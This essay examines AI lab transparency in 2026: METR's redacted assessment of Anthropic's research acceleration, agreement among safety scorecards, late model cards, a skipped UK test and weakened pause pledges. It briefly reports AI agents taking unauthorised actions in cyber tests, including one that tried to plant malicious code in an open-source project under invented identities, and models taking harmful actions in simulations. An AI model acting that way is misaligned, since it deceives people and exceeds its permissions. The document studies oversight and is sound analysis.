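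Publishing the examples might have helped people evade the monitoring, but a general warning that the examples were less reassuring than the published evidence would have revealed little. METR published such a warning without redactions, so Anthropic could presumably have given one in August. Readers waited more than nine weeks for it, and Anthropic had the power to block it.

In their review, Jurkovic and colleagues could read the examples but could not check them against Anthropic's records or find examples that Anthropic had left out of both the public and private versions.

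### How fast Anthropic was improving its models

METR had far more access for the two texts it published on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two or three full-time METR employees spent just over eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews with Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI.

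The longer text, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The evaluators were highly uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's best models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. For example, a company whose best models had been gaining 15 points a year would gain 28.5 points a year at the faster rate.

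| Method | Speed of progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, from Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About twice, with 1.3 or 3 times no surprise |

The confidence interval accounts for noise in the scores but not for uncertainty about the method. The range in the second row also shows how much the estimate depends on the analyst's choices, and its lower end represents hardly any acceleration. One such choice is when the faster period begins. Anthropic's April system card for Mythos Preview estimated a speed-up of 1.86 times if the trend changed with Claude Opus 4.5, and of about 4.3 times if it changed with Opus 4.6. Only a few models came after either date, so moving the start date by one release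 could more than double the estimate.

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when it includes every developer's models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

METR also guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. If so, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), and the rest of the acceleration would have come from other causes, such as more computing power. METR called its guess substantially uncertain, and thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025.

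### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The difference between 1.7, 1.9 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety framework sets a threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The increase must also be plausibly due to AI automating research, not to more computing power or other resources. In its second text of 5 November, a review of the automated research section, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

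*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version. Readers of the public version had little reason to suspect this. Anthropic's central estimate of the speed-up was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators (measures meant to give early notice of a change) implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

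Anthropic can defend the public sentence as an accurate statement of its best guess, since its central estimate was below two and it expected the true figure to be lower still if that estimate was wrong. But the sentence would also have been true with a central estimate of 1.4, and a reader who assumed that figure would have thought the threshold was a long way off. The framework called for a judgement about whether progress had doubled, so the company's doubt on that point was probably the most useful thing it could have told the public. Removing the doubt also did more harm than removing a supporting figure would have, because a reader who sees that a figure is missing knows the argument is incomplete, but can't tell that from a confident sentence.

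It is hard to see how a rival could have used the missing words, which don't describe how to train a model. They might have suggested how far ahead Anthropic was, but by late September the company's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, and in November Anthropic allowed METR to publish the 1.97 figure. Even if the figure was more sensitive in August, Anthropic could have written "close to a factor of 2, and possibly above it" without giving the exact number.

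METR (2026) found that a small staff survey could not support the conclusion of Anthropic's February report, and recommended that the company report other evidence that would give earlier notice of progress. By August, Anthropic had at least one such measure, but the public could not see how close its value was to two.

### The evidence missing from METR's own text

Anthropic then made further redactions before METR's findings reached readers. It let METR freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said these redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

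This explanation is credible for much of what METR saw. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of the data, which included measurements from several stages of training, the computing power used in each area and forecasts of a future model's results. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) A competitor that knew where Anthropic used its computing power, and with what results, could copy the successful choices and skip the failures. The explanation also fits Anthropic's public position. On 12 September, during METR's assessment, its chief executive Dario Amodei urged the industry to improve AI more slowly.

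But the redacted information is also commercially valuable. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the company was preparing for what could be the largest public share offering ever. The phrase "could accelerate other AI developers" describes a danger to the public and a loss to shareholders equally well. Anthropic gives this one reason for everything it removed, so readers can't tell whether it fits some redactions better than others.

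METR made the redactions less of a problem by including a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It said the table, together with descriptions elsewhere in the text, covers every redaction that mattered to its conclusions. This is much better than an unexplained gap, because readers can see when a conclusion depends on hidden material and give it less weight. They still can't tell how much less weight to give it. METR admitted that some redactions were hard even to describe clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

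Mowshowitz infers that METR had a stronger case than the benchmark analysis it was allowed to publish. That is possible, but METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to put it together. Even highly informative evidence can leave experts in disagreement, and the missing parts may not all have pointed to faster progress.

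### What a reader could work out alone

A careful reader of the August report alone could have concluded that Anthropic had become less sure of its models' alignment, that its tests of research ability were nearing their limits, and that AI was already speeding up its work. The report did not reveal that the company considered a doubling of that work's pace plausible, or that its monitoring looked weaker in private than in the published version.

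Readers can't settle from public models alone whether progress has sped up. Mowshowitz accepts that someone who looked only at those models could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same. Adding Anthropic's latest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times, the figure in the system card for one of its smaller Haiku models, to about 1.9. METR's published chart includes points for the internal models, so readers can dispute the trend line or the date at which it bends, but they can't rerun the tests behind the scores. Anyone who relies on the 1.9 figure has to trust that Anthropic measured its unreleased models properly and that METR would have noticed if it hadn't.

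Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted text. She concluded from METR's public findings and Anthropic's framework that the company had probably already crossed its threshold, and an outsider could have followed the same steps. Her conclusion is somewhat stronger than the main measurement supports. An estimate of 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, implies roughly even odds that the true figure is above two, before allowing for other ways of analysing the data. The wording of the threshold gives her reading some support, because it also counts progress that Anthropic expects. In a filing for its share sale that same week, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

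Three of METR's findings require much more trust:

- that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration
- that nothing in view would stop progress from accelerating further
- that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than it looked.

The first finding is a guess by people who saw evidence the reader can't see. Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, such as a shortage of computing power, so a reader who doubts the second finding has almost nothing specific to dispute. METR described the third finding in general terms, so outside readers can't tell whether the withheld examples show a few lapses or a serious weakness.

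METR probably reported its views honestly, since its November findings were awkward for a company that controls its access, and according to Mowshowitz its team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. But the hidden evidence allowed several interpretations, and other experts might have reached a different view of what was driving progress if it had been published. As it is, the public has only METR's interpretation of what may be the most important trend in the industry.

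### What would settle whether the redactions were justified

METR could tell readers more without revealing secrets by publishing the estimate it would have made from the public evidence alone next to the one it made from all the evidence. If the two were close, the redactions would have reduced readers' confidence but not changed their conclusion. If the public evidence supported an estimate of 1.4 and the full evidence supported 2.2, readers would know that the public evidence was misleading, and in which direction. Mowshowitz's commentary includes a section headed "The Public Information Alone Could Suggest Slower Speedup", which suggests that the gap may be real.

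METR's conclusions about speed don't show whether a rival could have used the redacted material. To find out, someone would have to go through the redactions one at a time and ask what a competent competitor would do differently after reading each. A current employee of another developer couldn't be given the text, but a former one with no shares in either company might do it well. By the standard set out earlier, redacting measurements of training would probably be justified, but redacting the company's doubts about the factor of two probably would not.

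Anthropic could also set a date for publishing the redacted details of how it trained a model in the summer of 2026, since a redaction with no end date looks more like ordinary commercial secrecy. The details should be worth much less to competitors once they have built better models. Publishing them would let readers check METR's interpretation and see whether the secrets were as valuable as Anthropic had implied.

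Another independent reader would help in the meantime. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a risk report, but Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so for this one. Governments could ask as well. Mowshowitz, taking up a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper, wants the US Congress to subpoena METR's full text. Legislators could take technical advice in private and, without publishing the text, tell the public whether the redactions protected research secrets or hid doubts that readers should have known about. They would need advisers who are as capable as METR's staff and whose future access does not depend on Anthropic's goodwill.

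## Do the scorecards agree, and what do they reward?

Readers without time for a 186-page risk report can turn to a scorecard. A high score might mean that a company is safe, that it discloses a lot, or that it is good at answering graders' questions. If scorecards with different methods rank companies similarly, the rankings probably reflect some common quality, though it may not be safety.

### Five companies on three lists

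Three assessments came out in December 2025: the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, and SaferAI's grades for safety frameworks. Only five developers appear in all three. The SaferAI figures below come from a 2026 revision, which still covers Anthropic's May 2025 framework.

| Company | Transparency index (out of 100) | AI Safety Index (out of 4.3) | SaferAI |
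|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 (1st) | 2.67 (1st) | 34% (1st) |
| OpenAI | 35 (3rd) | 2.31 (2nd) | 33% (2nd) |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 41 (2nd) | 2.08 (3rd) | 20% (4th) |
| Meta | 31 (4th) | 1.10 (5th) | 21% (3rd) |
| xAI | 14 (5th) | 1.17 (4th) | 16% (5th) |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings match. It is 1 if they are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. To calculate it, take the difference between each company's two ranks, square it and add up the squares. For five companies the formula is:

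correlation = 1 − (6 × sum of squares) ÷ (5 × 24) = 1 − (sum of squares ÷ 20)

| Pair | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI | Sum of squares | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency index and AI Safety Index | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 |
| Transparency index and SaferAI | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 0.7 |
| AI Safety Index and SaferAI | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 0.7 |

Correlations this high can arise by chance when only five companies are ranked. Of the 120 possible rankings, 14 correlate with a given list at 0.7 or higher, so a random ranking would reach 0.7 about one time in nine, and 0.8 one time in 15. Three random rankings would agree as closely as these three do less than one time in 20, which is stronger evidence that the lists reflect a common quality. But the lists are not independent, because they rely on many of the same public documents and the institute's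 reviewers used SaferAI's categories to grade safety frameworks.

The correlations are also fragile. Without Anthropic, which came first on every list, they fall to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.4. Adding Amazon, which appears in both the transparency index and the SaferAI study, lowers the correlation between those two from 0.7 to 0.54. But Meta and xAI were only 0.07 points apart in the AI Safety Index, and Meta and Google DeepMind were one percentage point apart in SaferAI's grades. If both pairs had swapped places, the three correlations would have been 0.9, 0.9 and 1. The figures are therefore about as consistent with near-perfect agreement as with agreement on little more than Anthropic's lead.

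### Why Google and Meta change places

Google scored six points higher than OpenAI in the transparency index, mainly because it disclosed more about where its training data came from and how it releases models. OpenAI scored much higher on risks and safeguards. If the index had counted only its ten indicators on those two subjects, its correlation with each of the other two lists would have been about 0.87. Much of the index's disagreement with those lists therefore comes from topics that have little to do with catastrophic risk.

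Meta placed third in the SaferAI study for a different reason. Stelling and colleagues graded only the text of each framework, and Meta's describes threat scenarios in unusually explicit terms, including the steps that could lead to each catastrophic outcome. Meta scored 41% for these scenarios, the highest of the twelve companies. Google DeepMind's framework relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary", which lowered its score. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also counts research and model cards, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

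But even people who grade the same frameworks under the same headings can disagree. In the Future of Life Institute's winter edition, reviewers gave Google DeepMind's framework 2.45 points, close to Anthropic's 2.65 and far above Meta's 1.62. They praised Google DeepMind for covering manipulation and misalignment. They thought Meta had set its threshold for action too high, which SaferAI's criteria do not test.

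xAI's narrow lead over Meta in that edition may partly reflect who answered the institute's survey. xAI did and Meta did not, and xAI got a C for information sharing while Meta got a D-. By July 2026 they had swapped places: Meta had answered the survey and risen to fourth of nine, while xAI had not and had dropped to seventh. The survey can't explain the whole change, because xAI's grades for risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance fell too.

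### Would other graders give the same scores?

The transparency index offers the best evidence on this point, because Wan and colleagues published how often its two graders agreed (89% of the time). Some of that agreement was luck. The average score before companies responded was about 31 out of 100, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree about 57% of the time. The graders' 89% is roughly three-quarters of the way from 57% to 100%, which is good. But they still disagreed at first on almost 11 indicators per company, and the final gaps between companies were smaller than that, with five points between Anthropic and Google and six between Google and OpenAI. The graders settled their disagreements by discussion, and another pair might have settled enough of them differently to change the companies' order.

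At SaferAI, one researcher graded most of the criteria, another graded governance, and two more checked the results. Stelling and colleagues give no agreement rate, but they publish the reasoning behind all 780 scores, with quotations from the frameworks. A company that thinks it deserves a higher score can therefore point to the sentence it believes the graders misread.

Of the scorecards, the AI Safety Index relies most on personal judgement, and that judgement is the hardest for outsiders to check because individual grades are confidential. If four reviewers grade each domain and their grades typically differ from the average by half a point, the choice of reviewers would typically move a company's overall score by about 0.1. That is more than the winter gap between Meta and xAI but much less than the 0.36 gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. Outsiders can't check the half-point assumption,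 but the institute could publish the spread of grades in each domain without revealing who gave which.

Letter grades can also make a tiny change look important. OpenAI fell from C+ to C between the winter and summer editions because its score dropped from 2.31 to 2.28. In that time, two reviewers left the panel, one joined, and the Future of Life Institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use. Any of these changes could account for the 0.03-point drop. Still, the institute kept all 35 of its winter indicators, so its scores are easier to compare over time than those of the transparency index, which replaced or rewrote most of its questions in 2025. SaferAI now keeps its method fixed, but its first ratings, in 2024, covered all of a company's public documents.

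All three scorecards depend heavily on companies' own statements. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. A false claim could therefore raise a company's score on all three scorecards, and the agreement among them would make the claim look more credible.

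### Graders' ties and opinions

Kevin Klyman, one of the lead researchers on the transparency index, joined Google in October 2025. Wan and colleagues disclose this and say the scores were final by then. They also used an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4 to look for evidence about six companies, including Anthropic and xAI. The researchers checked everything the agent found, which protects against false credit but would not catch evidence the agent missed.

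The concern with the AI Safety Index is that it partly rewards agreement with its publisher's policy views. In October 2025 the institute issued a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. One of the ten indicators on information sharing is whether a company has endorsed this statement, and another is whether it answered the institute's survey. If reviewers weighted all ten equally, these two would make up a fifth of that domain and about 3% of the overall score. A further indicator covers a company's position on AI safety laws.

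Some reviewers also hold strong public views. On the Future of Life Institute's results page, David Krueger calls companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". Another reviewer, Sneha Revanur, leads Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. They can still be good judges of a safety framework, and experts without opinions would be hard to find. A company's lobbying may also be better evidence of its priorities than its published principles. But readers who disagree with the institute about legislation may find the grades for risk assessment and safety frameworks more useful than the total.

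### How each scorecard treats silence

Suppose four companies have equally dangerous models. The first tests its model for dangerous abilities and publishes an alarming result. The second gets the same result and hides it. The third never runs the test and doesn't disclose that, while the fourth also skips the test but admits it.

| What the company does | Transparency index, "risks evaluation" | SaferAI | AI Safety Index |
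|---|---|---|---|
| Publishes the bad result | 1 point | No effect | Credit for testing and openness, but the result may count against it |
| Hides the bad result | 0 | No effect | No credit |
| Never tests and says nothing | 0 | No effect | No credit |
| Admits it never tested | 0 | No effect | Reviewers decide |

A company that publishes the risks it finds scores only one point out of 100 higher on the transparency index than one that never looked for any. Publishing could hurt the company much more than that point helps it, since a published risk could be used in a lawsuit.

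SaferAI grades what a company promises, so the test result does not affect the score. A company scores 0% on any criterion its framework does not mention, and explaining an omission may not help much. Cohere explains in its framework that it leaves out nuclear and radiological risks and self-replicating AI because it considers the research on them immature, but it still scored no more than 10% for justifying its exclusions.

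Disclosure can help a company in one domain of the AI Safety Index and hurt it in another. Google DeepMind acknowledged that it pays its external evaluators, and the winter edition advised it to stop choosing and paying them selectively. Meta, which had not answered the survey, received no advice about payment, but its grade for risk assessment was D, against Google DeepMind's C+. Withholding information protects a company less in the "current harms" domain, which uses outside benchmarks that researchers can run on a released model whether or not its developer publishes anything.

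None of the three scorecards reliably distinguishes a company that hid a bad result from one that never ran the test. Graders could do so by asking separately whether the company ran the test and what it found. A company that admitted it had not run the test would earn a point for the first answer and none for the second, so it would score higher than one that said nothing.

### Does scoring make companies disclose more?

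The Future of Life Institute (2026) lists "reputational pressure" among the aims of its index. The best evidence that scoring can work this way comes from the transparency index. In 2024, participating companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Several revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their models, and new information earned AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer about half of their points. The companies disclosed these facts in reports that the index had asked them to write, so at least some of the facts would probably not have been published otherwise.

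The study of the White House commitments had found no public evidence from 11 of 16 companies on how they protected model weights. In 2025, Wan and colleagues found that eight of their 13 companies disclosed such measures, partly because the index had prompted new disclosures. The two studies covered different companies, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that some companies could easily have disclosed this information earlier.

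Companies that cooperate with graders were probably more open to begin with. Six indicators in the transparency index depend on something a company has already made public, such as its code or model weights, so a company can't earn those points by filling in a form. Every company earned two of the six, for its terms of use and change log. On the other four, companies that wrote their own reports averaged 2.6 points and the rest averaged 1.5. The 29-point gap in total scores between the two groups therefore overstates how much cooperation raises a score.

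The effect of scoring may not last. AI21 Labs disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but withheld all three in 2025, and the number of companies writing reports for the index fell from 14 to seven.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the five companies that completed the Future of Life Institute's survey for the winter 2025 edition. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, called the five responses "a win for transparency". The next edition also had five respondents, but out of nine companies instead of eight. Answering the survey is itself an indicator, so a company can raise its score slightly just by taking part.

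### Writing to the test

A company can also improve its score without becoming safer. In 2025 the transparency index gave companies sample answers for the first time, and almost every answer from IBM, the highest scorer, followed the samples' format. After seeing its draft score, AI21 Labs answered graders' questions about a model it had already released and gained 19 points, more than the final gap between Anthropic and Meta.

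Companies could reach the 51% ceiling on SaferAI's scale by copying one another's frameworks, without changing what their staff do. Stelling and colleagues recognise that public grading may encourage companies to make promises mainly for their reputation. However, large developers in California risk a fine if they break such promises.

The Future of Life Institute presents its advice to companies as ways to improve their scores "with relatively modest effort". Some of that advice would be worth following whatever the company's motive. If a company publishes a whistleblower policy only to get a better grade, its employees still have a policy to rely on. Trying to raise scores does more harm when it diverts staff from work that no indicator covers, such as better elicitation, which earns no points in the transparency index.

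Letting expert graders use their own judgment makes this kind of gaming harder, because a company can't be sure which details they will value, and they can ignore empty paperwork. But it also makes unfair grades harder to challenge. A scorecard could combine fixed questions, which readers can check, with a few that graders choose after the company has submitted its evidence.

### Do higher scores predict fewer failures?

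The institute's winter grades allow a rough check of whether companies with better safety frameworks also score better for current harms. The "current harms" domain relies partly on how models perform in safety tests, so it is closer to an outcome than a written policy is. Across all eight companies, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.59. The three leaders account for the positive correlation, and among the other five companies it was about −0.67. DeepSeek (1.67) and Alibaba Cloud (1.43) had no published framework but scored higher for current harms than Meta (1.33) and xAI (0.57), which had published frameworks.

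This means that a good framework grade is weak evidence of how a company's current models behave, but not that frameworks are useless. Five companies are too few to establish a negative relationship, and the domain also covers watermarking, which Chinese law requires. The benchmarks also mostly measure everyday faults, whereas the frameworks are meant to prevent catastrophes.

A proper study would record each company's score first, then count its failures over the following year or two. Catastrophes are too rare for this, so researchers would have to count lesser failures, such as successful jailbreaks, unauthorised actions by AI agents and broken safety promises. Outsiders would have to find these failures, for example by having one team attack every company's models with the same methods and budget. If the study relied on incidents companies reported, the most candid companies would appear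 the least safe. The study would also have to allow for differences in how capable and widely used the models are.

Researchers could test whether scores predict failures by following the same companies over several years and checking whether failures fall after a score rises. Comparing companies once would not be enough, because there are too few frontier developers. If the true correlation between scores and failures were −0.5, researchers would need about 29 companies for an 80% chance of detecting it.

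An experiment could go further by having graders write 40 questions, each tied to a particular kind of failure. They would publicly score each company on a random 20 and privately grade it on all 40. Ten companies would give 400 company-question pairs to compare. If answers improved only on their 20 public questions, companies would be working to raise their scores. If the attack team also found fewer failures of the kinds those questions covered, the scoring would have made the models safer.

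## Does voluntary reporting survive competition?

Scorecards grade what a company has already published. Someone who relies on system cards, such as a hospital choosing a model or an official deciding whether to propose a new law, also has to guess whether the next card will appear on time and whether it will be as detailed if the results are bad. A company can end its voluntary reporting at any time, and competition gives it reasons to do so.

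A rough calculation suggests that developers have the most reason to report candidly when they expect trust to matter for many releases. Suppose a candid safety report earns a developer trust worth 10 points at each later release, and after every release there is a 90% chance that this trust will still matter at the next one. The future trust is then worth 90 points (10 × 0.9 ÷ 0.1), so the developer will publish a bad result even if it loses 40 points in sales by doing so. If the developer comes to believe that the next few months will decide the race, the 90% might fall to 50%. The future trust is then worth only 10 points, and the developer will hide the same result. Voluntary reporting is likely to be weakest when competition is closest, which may also be when models are most dangerous.

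Readers can look for early signs that competition is weakening voluntary reporting by checking whether a developer's reporting is timely and consistent. Reporting is timely if the developer publishes a model's card no later than the day outsiders can use the model. It is consistent if the developer covers the same subjects in similar detail for each major model, whatever the results.

Consistent publication also makes a missing card more informative. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is risky. One developer publishes its card on release day 95% of the time when the model is safe and 50% of the time when it is risky, so a missing card raises the estimated risk to 71%. Another publishes on time 50% of the time when its model is safe and 40% of the time when it is risky, so a missing card raises the estimate to 23%. Because an erratic developer attracts less suspicion each time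 it fails to publish, readers should judge its record over several releases.

### Late and missing cards in 2025

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and published its model card three weeks later, on 16 April. Google explained that the first version was an experimental release. The card was only about six pages long.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 to software developers on 14 April 2025 without a system card. The company said it would not publish one because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. In May it published some safety scores for the model on a web page.

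xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 and published a card about six weeks later. An adviser to the company said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but customers could not see the results when they started using it. This delay is the hardest of the three to excuse, because Grok 4 was xAI's most capable model and exceeded the cyberattack thresholds in the company's own draft framework.

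OpenAI had the best excuse for releasing GPT-4.1 without a card. Two days later it released o3, a more capable model, with a full card, and a weaker model probably adds little danger. But readers need at least a few test results to confirm that a model is weaker in the ways that matter for safety. Google's excuse that its model was experimental is poor, since an experimental model that anyone can use can do as much harm as a finished one. Both companies relied on labels they chose themselves. A reporting deadline tied to outside access would leave less room for this, and California's law now sets one for new frontier models.

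### The 2026 cards

Anthropic published its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, the day it launched them. According to the card, they are the same model with different safeguards. Fable blocks some biology and cybersecurity tasks that Mythos will do for vetted users. Anthropic also published an unflattering result. In simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs, down from roughly 80% for Mythos 5 (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). Anthropic cautioned that the test does not predict real-world behaviour, but because it reported the same measure for both models, readers can at least see the direction of change.

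In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad set of tests and use of outside testers. It also praised Anthropic's tests for scheming and automated research, including their elicitation. It praised Google DeepMind and Meta mostly for other things, such as the coverage of their safety frameworks. A reader who wants test evidence will probably learn more from OpenAI and Anthropic.

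Page counts are a poor way to compare model cards. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7 runs to 232 pages, nearly 40 times the length of Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A difference that large probably reflects how much each company disclosed, but smaller differences may not. In spring 2025, OpenAI's card for o3 was about 30 pages long and Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 was about 120. Yet in Reed and colleagues' comparison of biology tests, the best-reported test in Anthropic's card was reported no better than the best-reported test in OpenAI's. Most of Anthropic's extra pages covered other subjects, which was useful to some readers but did not make the biology results easier to check.

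### The British test that Anthropic skipped

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models, usually before release and always with the developer's consent. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic released the model in early September 2026 without submitting it, the first time the company had bypassed the institute. The institute tested OpenAI's Astra model at about the same time.

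The institute lost a set of scores and a chance to influence the safeguards. Anthropic had previously given it versions of models from several stages of development, along with early safeguards to attack, and had changed its defences in response to what the testers found. A later test can still find problems, but too late to change the safeguards before launch.

Anthropic did not directly explain its decision. The closest it came was saying in its launch post that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to expand access. This explanation is incomplete because, as Ticong points out, the institute had tested Mythos 5, which Anthropic had also restricted to selected American organisations.

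Readers could also reasonably have wondered whether Anthropic was avoiding the institute because its findings had embarrassed the company. Weeks earlier, the institute had reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents in cyber tests, 17 of them involving Mythos 5. In one case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code. The institute had deliberately turned off the cyber safeguards and allowed internet access. Anthropic responded by pausing some external cyber tests.

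A different explanation emerged on 24 September. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British testers until American officials had examined them. A senior official said this had been the policy "with every new frontier model". That seems inconsistent with the British tests of Mythos 5 and Astra, unless American officials had checked those models first. Anthropic declined to comment. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the request also covered models the two companies had launched on 22 September, which would make Claude Opus 5.5 the second Anthropic model in a month to miss the British tests.

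The administration then reversed its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models. But he added that a country relying on foreign technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

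The White House request makes the missed test weaker evidence against Anthropic than it seemed in early September. The episode shows that a voluntary arrangement can fail even if the developer would like to continue, but it is not evidence that competition caused the gap. A British law might not have helped, since a duty that applied only to models on sale in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1. With almost no effort, Anthropic could have helped readers by stating in its card that the institute had not tested the model and who had made that decision.

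### How four companies weakened their pledges to pause

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic's case is the best documented.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) promised that the company would not build or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk "below acceptable levels". *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

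Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons, but security strong enough to stop a foreign government from stealing a model became a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguards if they were more effective and cost about the same.

Anthropic's old promise was already weaker than it sounded because it had an escape clause. GovAI traces the clause to the first version in 2023, which allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival heading for imminent catastrophe. Under the second version, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

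Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the danger depends on what every developer does. It argues that if a careful company pauses while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the company that paused will lose influence and its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

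Another of Anthropic's reasons was that its thresholds had proved much more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available before the trials finished. The company also thought the strictest safeguards might be impossible without government help. According to GovAI, Anthropic also argued that the old policy had given it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger a pause.

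The argument about competitors is plausible, but it assumes that a pause would not persuade anyone else to slow down. GovAI thinks a pause could have encouraged collective action and shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. Because Anthropic would lose a great deal of money by pausing, outsiders have reason to want more evidence for the argument than it gave.

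The other three changed course in different ways:

- **OpenAI.** Its first framework, in December 2023, allowed it to deploy only models whose risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, whatever its rivals did. It may now adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without similar protection.
- **Google DeepMind.** Its May 2024 framework said it would put deployment or development on hold, or take other precautions, if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready. The February 2025 version presented its safeguards as recommendations for the industry and said that Google's own adoption might depend on what others did.
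- **Meta.** Its February 2025 framework said it would stop developing a model that reached a "critical" level of risk. The institute includes Meta among the four, but its key findings do not set the old wording beside the new, so this is the weakest of the four cases.

The institute's reviewers called these changes a "moving goalpost". Axios cautions that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. But anyone can compare the companies' texts, and Anthropic acknowledges the change.

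### What readers learn from an open retreat

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, accepted some of the criticism. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he wrote that the company had always been able to revise the policy but was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. One critic in the comments recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy did bind the company, and argued that a company has not committed to anything "if you can simply change the commitment any time". Karnofsky replied that he had always expected major changes to a new kind of policy, and that his earlier writing had proposed escape clauses. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything.

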